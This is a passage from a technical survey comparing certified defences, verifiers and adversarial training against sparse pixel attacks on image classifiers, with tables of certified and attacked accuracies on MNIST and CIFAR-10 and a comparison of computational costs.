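An attacker would need 19 pixels if they could change 60% of the affected copies, and 12 if they could change 80%. A moderately better attack could therefore lower the median considerably. But perhaps no choice of pixels changes much more than half of the affected copies, in which case most of the gap comes from the proof. The Pointwise study can't show which explanation is right.

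### Exact answers at three and four pixels

A verifier can close the gap completely on a small network. Two of the MNIST networks that Deng and colleagues tested have 3,604 neurons each. They appear to be the two small convolutional networks that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested, one trained normally and one adversarially, because they classify the same numbers of images correctly (98 and 94 out of 100). The adversarial training was probably against small changes to every pixel.

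| Changed pixels | Ordinary, proved robust | Ordinary, no known attack | Adversarially trained, proved robust | Adversarially trained, no known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87 | 87 | 84 | 84 |
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 |
| 5 | 69 | 73 | 67 | 67 |
| 6 | 49 | 64 | 55 | 62 |

For three and four changed pixels, the proofs and attacks together determine whether each network is robust on every image. The difference between the networks on these 100 images is therefore not caused by loose proofs or weak attacks. The ordinary network is robust to four changed pixels on 81 images and the adversarially trained network on 74. Part of this difference arises because the adversarially trained network mislabels four more unmodified images.

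At six pixels, the adversarially trained network has more images proved robust than the ordinary network (55 compared with 49), but also more images with a wrong label or a known attack (38 compared with 36). Either network could be the more robust one. The adversarially trained network has more proofs partly because it is easier to verify. These proofs took an average of 131 seconds, compared with 359 for the ordinary network.

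One pair of networks and 100 images can't establish a general rule. A difference of seven images could arise by chance if the two networks' results differed on a few dozen. But the result is consistent with the Pointwise study, in which training against L∞ perturbations lowered the median size of a successful attack from 9 pixels to 4. Adversarial training against a different kind of perturbation can apparently reduce L0 robustness on MNIST.

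The L0-trained networks in the same study come closest to providing a certificate for a network trained against sparse changes. The smallest, with 384 neurons, is robust on exactly 89 of 100 images when three pixels can change and 85 when four can. For five pixels the number is between 70 and 73, and for six it is between 49 and 61. But these networks were trained on provable bounds, so they do not show how tight a proof would be for a network trained on attacks, such as one trained with sTRADES.

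### CIFAR-10 at matched budgets

The next table lists certified accuracies and accuracies under attack for CIFAR-10, with budgets measured in whole pixels. The figures for ablation with 50 visible pixels come from the 500-image comparison described earlier, and the other certified accuracies come from Hammoudeh and Lowd. The attack results come from Zhong and Liu. Their attack changes a single 5-by-5 patch at 25 pixels and scattered pixels at smaller budgets, unless the table says otherwise.

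| Classifier | Kind of figure | Accuracy on unmodified images | 1 pixel | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, 50 visible pixels | certified | — | 74.6% | 63.6% | — | — | — | — |
| Ablation, set for large budgets | certified | — | — | — | — | — | — | 36.4% |
| Partition, 180 submodels, run-off | certified | — | — | — | — | — | — | 41.0% |
| Undefended | under attack | 93.9% | — | — | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
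| Trained against L1 (two networks) | under attack | 76.2–80.7% | — | — | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% | — |
| sAT | under attack | 80.9–86.4% | — | — | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% | — |
| sTRADES | under attack | 89.8–90.3% | — | — | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% (46.7% with patches) | 26.7% |

The table leaves out Chiang and colleagues' certified training, because their budgets probably count colour channels.

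Only the 25-pixel column contains both kinds of figure. The partition's certificate covers every choice of 25 pixels, including a 5-by-5 patch, so its true robust accuracy is at least 41.0%. The patch attack shows that sTRADES has a robust accuracy of at most 26.7%, which is at least 14 percentage points lower. Ablation is also at least 9 points ahead of sTRADES, apart from the small chance of error in its certificates. The 25-pixel budget was within what sTRADES had trained for, since it worked best when trained on attacks of up to 120 pixels.

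A single patch is a weaker attack on the undefended network than scattered pixels are, which is the only reason the network seems more robust at 25 pixels than at 20. For sTRADES, the patch is the stronger attack, apparently because the network has learned to resist scattered changes.

A certificate against a larger budget also holds for smaller ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.6% of the images against 24 pixels with the partition, so at least that share is robust to 20. This exceeds the 36.2% for sAT, so the partition is the more robust of the two at 20 pixels. The true robust accuracy of sTRADES at 20 pixels is at most 46.7%, so it may be higher or lower than the partition's. If it is higher, the difference is at most about five points.

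The partition with a certified median of 10 pixels is provably robust to 10 changed pixels on at least half of the test images, and it labels 75.0% of the unmodified images correctly. One of the L1-trained networks has almost the same accuracy, 76.2%, but its robust accuracy at 10 pixels is at most 43.2%. The partition's robust accuracy is therefore at least 6.8 points higher, while its accuracy on unmodified images is about one point lower. No network trained against L2 or L∞ reaches 50% robust accuracy at 10 pixels either.

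The comparison with sAT and sTRADES is unresolved at 10 pixels. Their upper limits of 57.4% and 71.6% are above one half, but neither network has been proven to reach one half.

### Defences designed for patches

Zhong and Liu also trained a version of sTRADES on 5-by-5 patches. It correctly labels 89.5% of the unmodified images and 55.9% of the images under a patch attack, more than twice the 26.7% for the version trained on scattered pixels. The partition's 41.0% is lower than 55.9%, but it holds for any 25 pixels, not only those in a patch.

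Certificates that cover only patches make a better comparison. For the same 5-by-5 squares, Hammoudeh and Lowd list certified accuracies of 57.7% for Levine and Feizi's derandomized smoothing and 60.0% for BagCert. Both are higher than the patch-trained network's accuracy under attack. BagCert's margin of about four points is clearly larger than the sampling error on 10,000 images.

Specialized certificates can depend heavily on the shape of the patch. For 24-pixel rectangles, derandomized smoothing certifies from 0% to 72.7% of the images, depending on the rectangle's proportions. The partition certifies 41.6% regardless of shape, and this guarantee also covers several patches at once.

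### The missing attacks and proofs

Zhong and Liu tested no certified classifiers with Sparse-AutoAttack. Hammoudeh and Lowd, and separately Pal and colleagues, certify their own classifiers in their main experiments but do not attack them. The gap between the best certified bounds and the classifiers' actual robustness is therefore unknown.

The partition would be the easiest voting classifier to attack, because each pixel affects only one submodel, so an attacker can examine the submodels separately. In the earlier example with 115 submodels, 60 voted "cat" and 33 voted "dog", which gave a 13-pixel certificate under the simple voting rule. This certificate is exact if at least 14 of the 60 "cat" submodels can each be switched to "dog" by changing one pixel. An attacker could search for these changes by setting each of the 1,024 pixels to each of the eight most extreme colours in turn, which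 would take 8,192 passes through the small networks.

Hammoudeh and Lowd note that their certificate for the simple vote is tight if an attacker can change a submodel's vote at will by changing one pixel. Each submodel receives only eight or nine pixels, so one pixel is a large part of its input. Many votes are therefore probably easy to change, and the certificates may be close to the true robustness.

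Proving robustness bounds for sTRADES would be much harder. Deng and colleagues considered at most three changed pixels on a small CIFAR-10 network, and sTRADES is a far larger network, a version of ResNet18. It also uses softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that has no separate "on" and "off" states. The integer programs that settle FocusBranch's hardest cases rely on those states, so they could not represent the network exactly.

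### What each approach costs

The three approaches need most of their computation at different times.

| Approach | Training | One prediction | One certificate or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, CIFAR-10 | One network | 10,000 passes | Up to 100,000 passes, 5.4 seconds |
| Partition, CIFAR-10 | 115 small networks, about 10 times as long as for ablation | 115 small passes | The same 115 passes, 7.3 milliseconds |
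| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 hours, with 20 attack steps per batch | One pass | Sparse-AutoAttack, about 9 seconds, no guarantee |
| FocusBranch, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at five pixels | Any method | One pass | Average for a successful proof: 75 seconds on fully connected networks, 151 on convolutional ones |

The timings come from different hardware. Hammoudeh and Lowd used a desktop graphics card, Zhong and Liu timed their attack on an older data-centre card, and Deng and colleagues used four much faster ones. Twofold or threefold differences therefore mean little, but hardware alone doesn't explain the differences between milliseconds, seconds and minutes.

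Testing an adversarially trained network takes about as long as certifying an ablation classifier. Sparse-AutoAttack took 148 minutes for 1,000 images, so it would take about 25 hours for the full CIFAR-10 test set. At 5.4 seconds per image, ablation would take 15 hours to certify that test set, and the partition would take 73 seconds.

Partition training also takes less time than you might expect from the number of networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd could train one CIFAR-10 submodel in as little as 60 seconds, so training 115 of them could take about two hours.

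A verifier spends much of its time on proof attempts that fail. At five pixels, FocusBranch took about 19 hours to complete its 641 proofs. The 99 undecided images could have taken up to 50 hours more, since each had a 30-minute limit. Only images that need a proof require this extra time, so ordinary predictions stay as fast as before.

### Choosing between them

The main arguments for adversarial training are its accuracy, speed and scale. Zhong and Liu trained a network on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, with images resized to 224 by 224 pixels. It labels 99.8% of the unmodified images correctly, and 85.4% when Sparse-AutoAttack can change 600 pixels. An undefended network labels only 0.3% correctly under the same attack. Voting is unlikely to give useful certificates at this budget, because to certify 600 pixels in an image of this size, ablation could leave at most 57 pixels visible.

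But the 85.4% is an upper limit, based on 500 images and on attacks that change scattered pixels. A patch attack might lower it much further, as it did for the ImageNet-100 network trained in the same way. Stickers on road signs are patch attacks.

No future attack can lower the certified accuracy of voting, and the 25-pixel comparison shows that this advantage is already practical. But voting is less accurate on unmodified images: the partition with 115 submodels labels 62.4% of them correctly, compared with 89.8% for sTRADES. If the version with 180 submodels is as accurate as the one with 115, it is guaranteed to label more images correctly overall than sTRADES only when attackers alter at least about two thirds of them. The larger version is probably somewhat less accurate, which would raise that share. Where attacks are rare but each success does great harm, overall accuracy is the wrong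 measure, and a user may prefer to accept only answers with a large enough certificate. The partition makes this easy because it computes the certificate from the same votes as the label.

Verifiers require no voting and don't reduce accuracy, and they can give an exact answer for a network already in use. They also provide a check on the other approaches. They showed that an ordinary network was robust to four changed pixels on 81 of the 100 MNIST images above, while ablation certified 79.1% of test images at that budget in Chiang and colleagues' comparison. A special defence may therefore add little at small budgets on easy data. Defences matter more at larger budgets, which verifiers can't yet handle. At six pixels, FocusBranch left 15 of the ordinary network's 64 candidates undecided, while voting certifies more than half of all MNIST images against 12 changed pixels.
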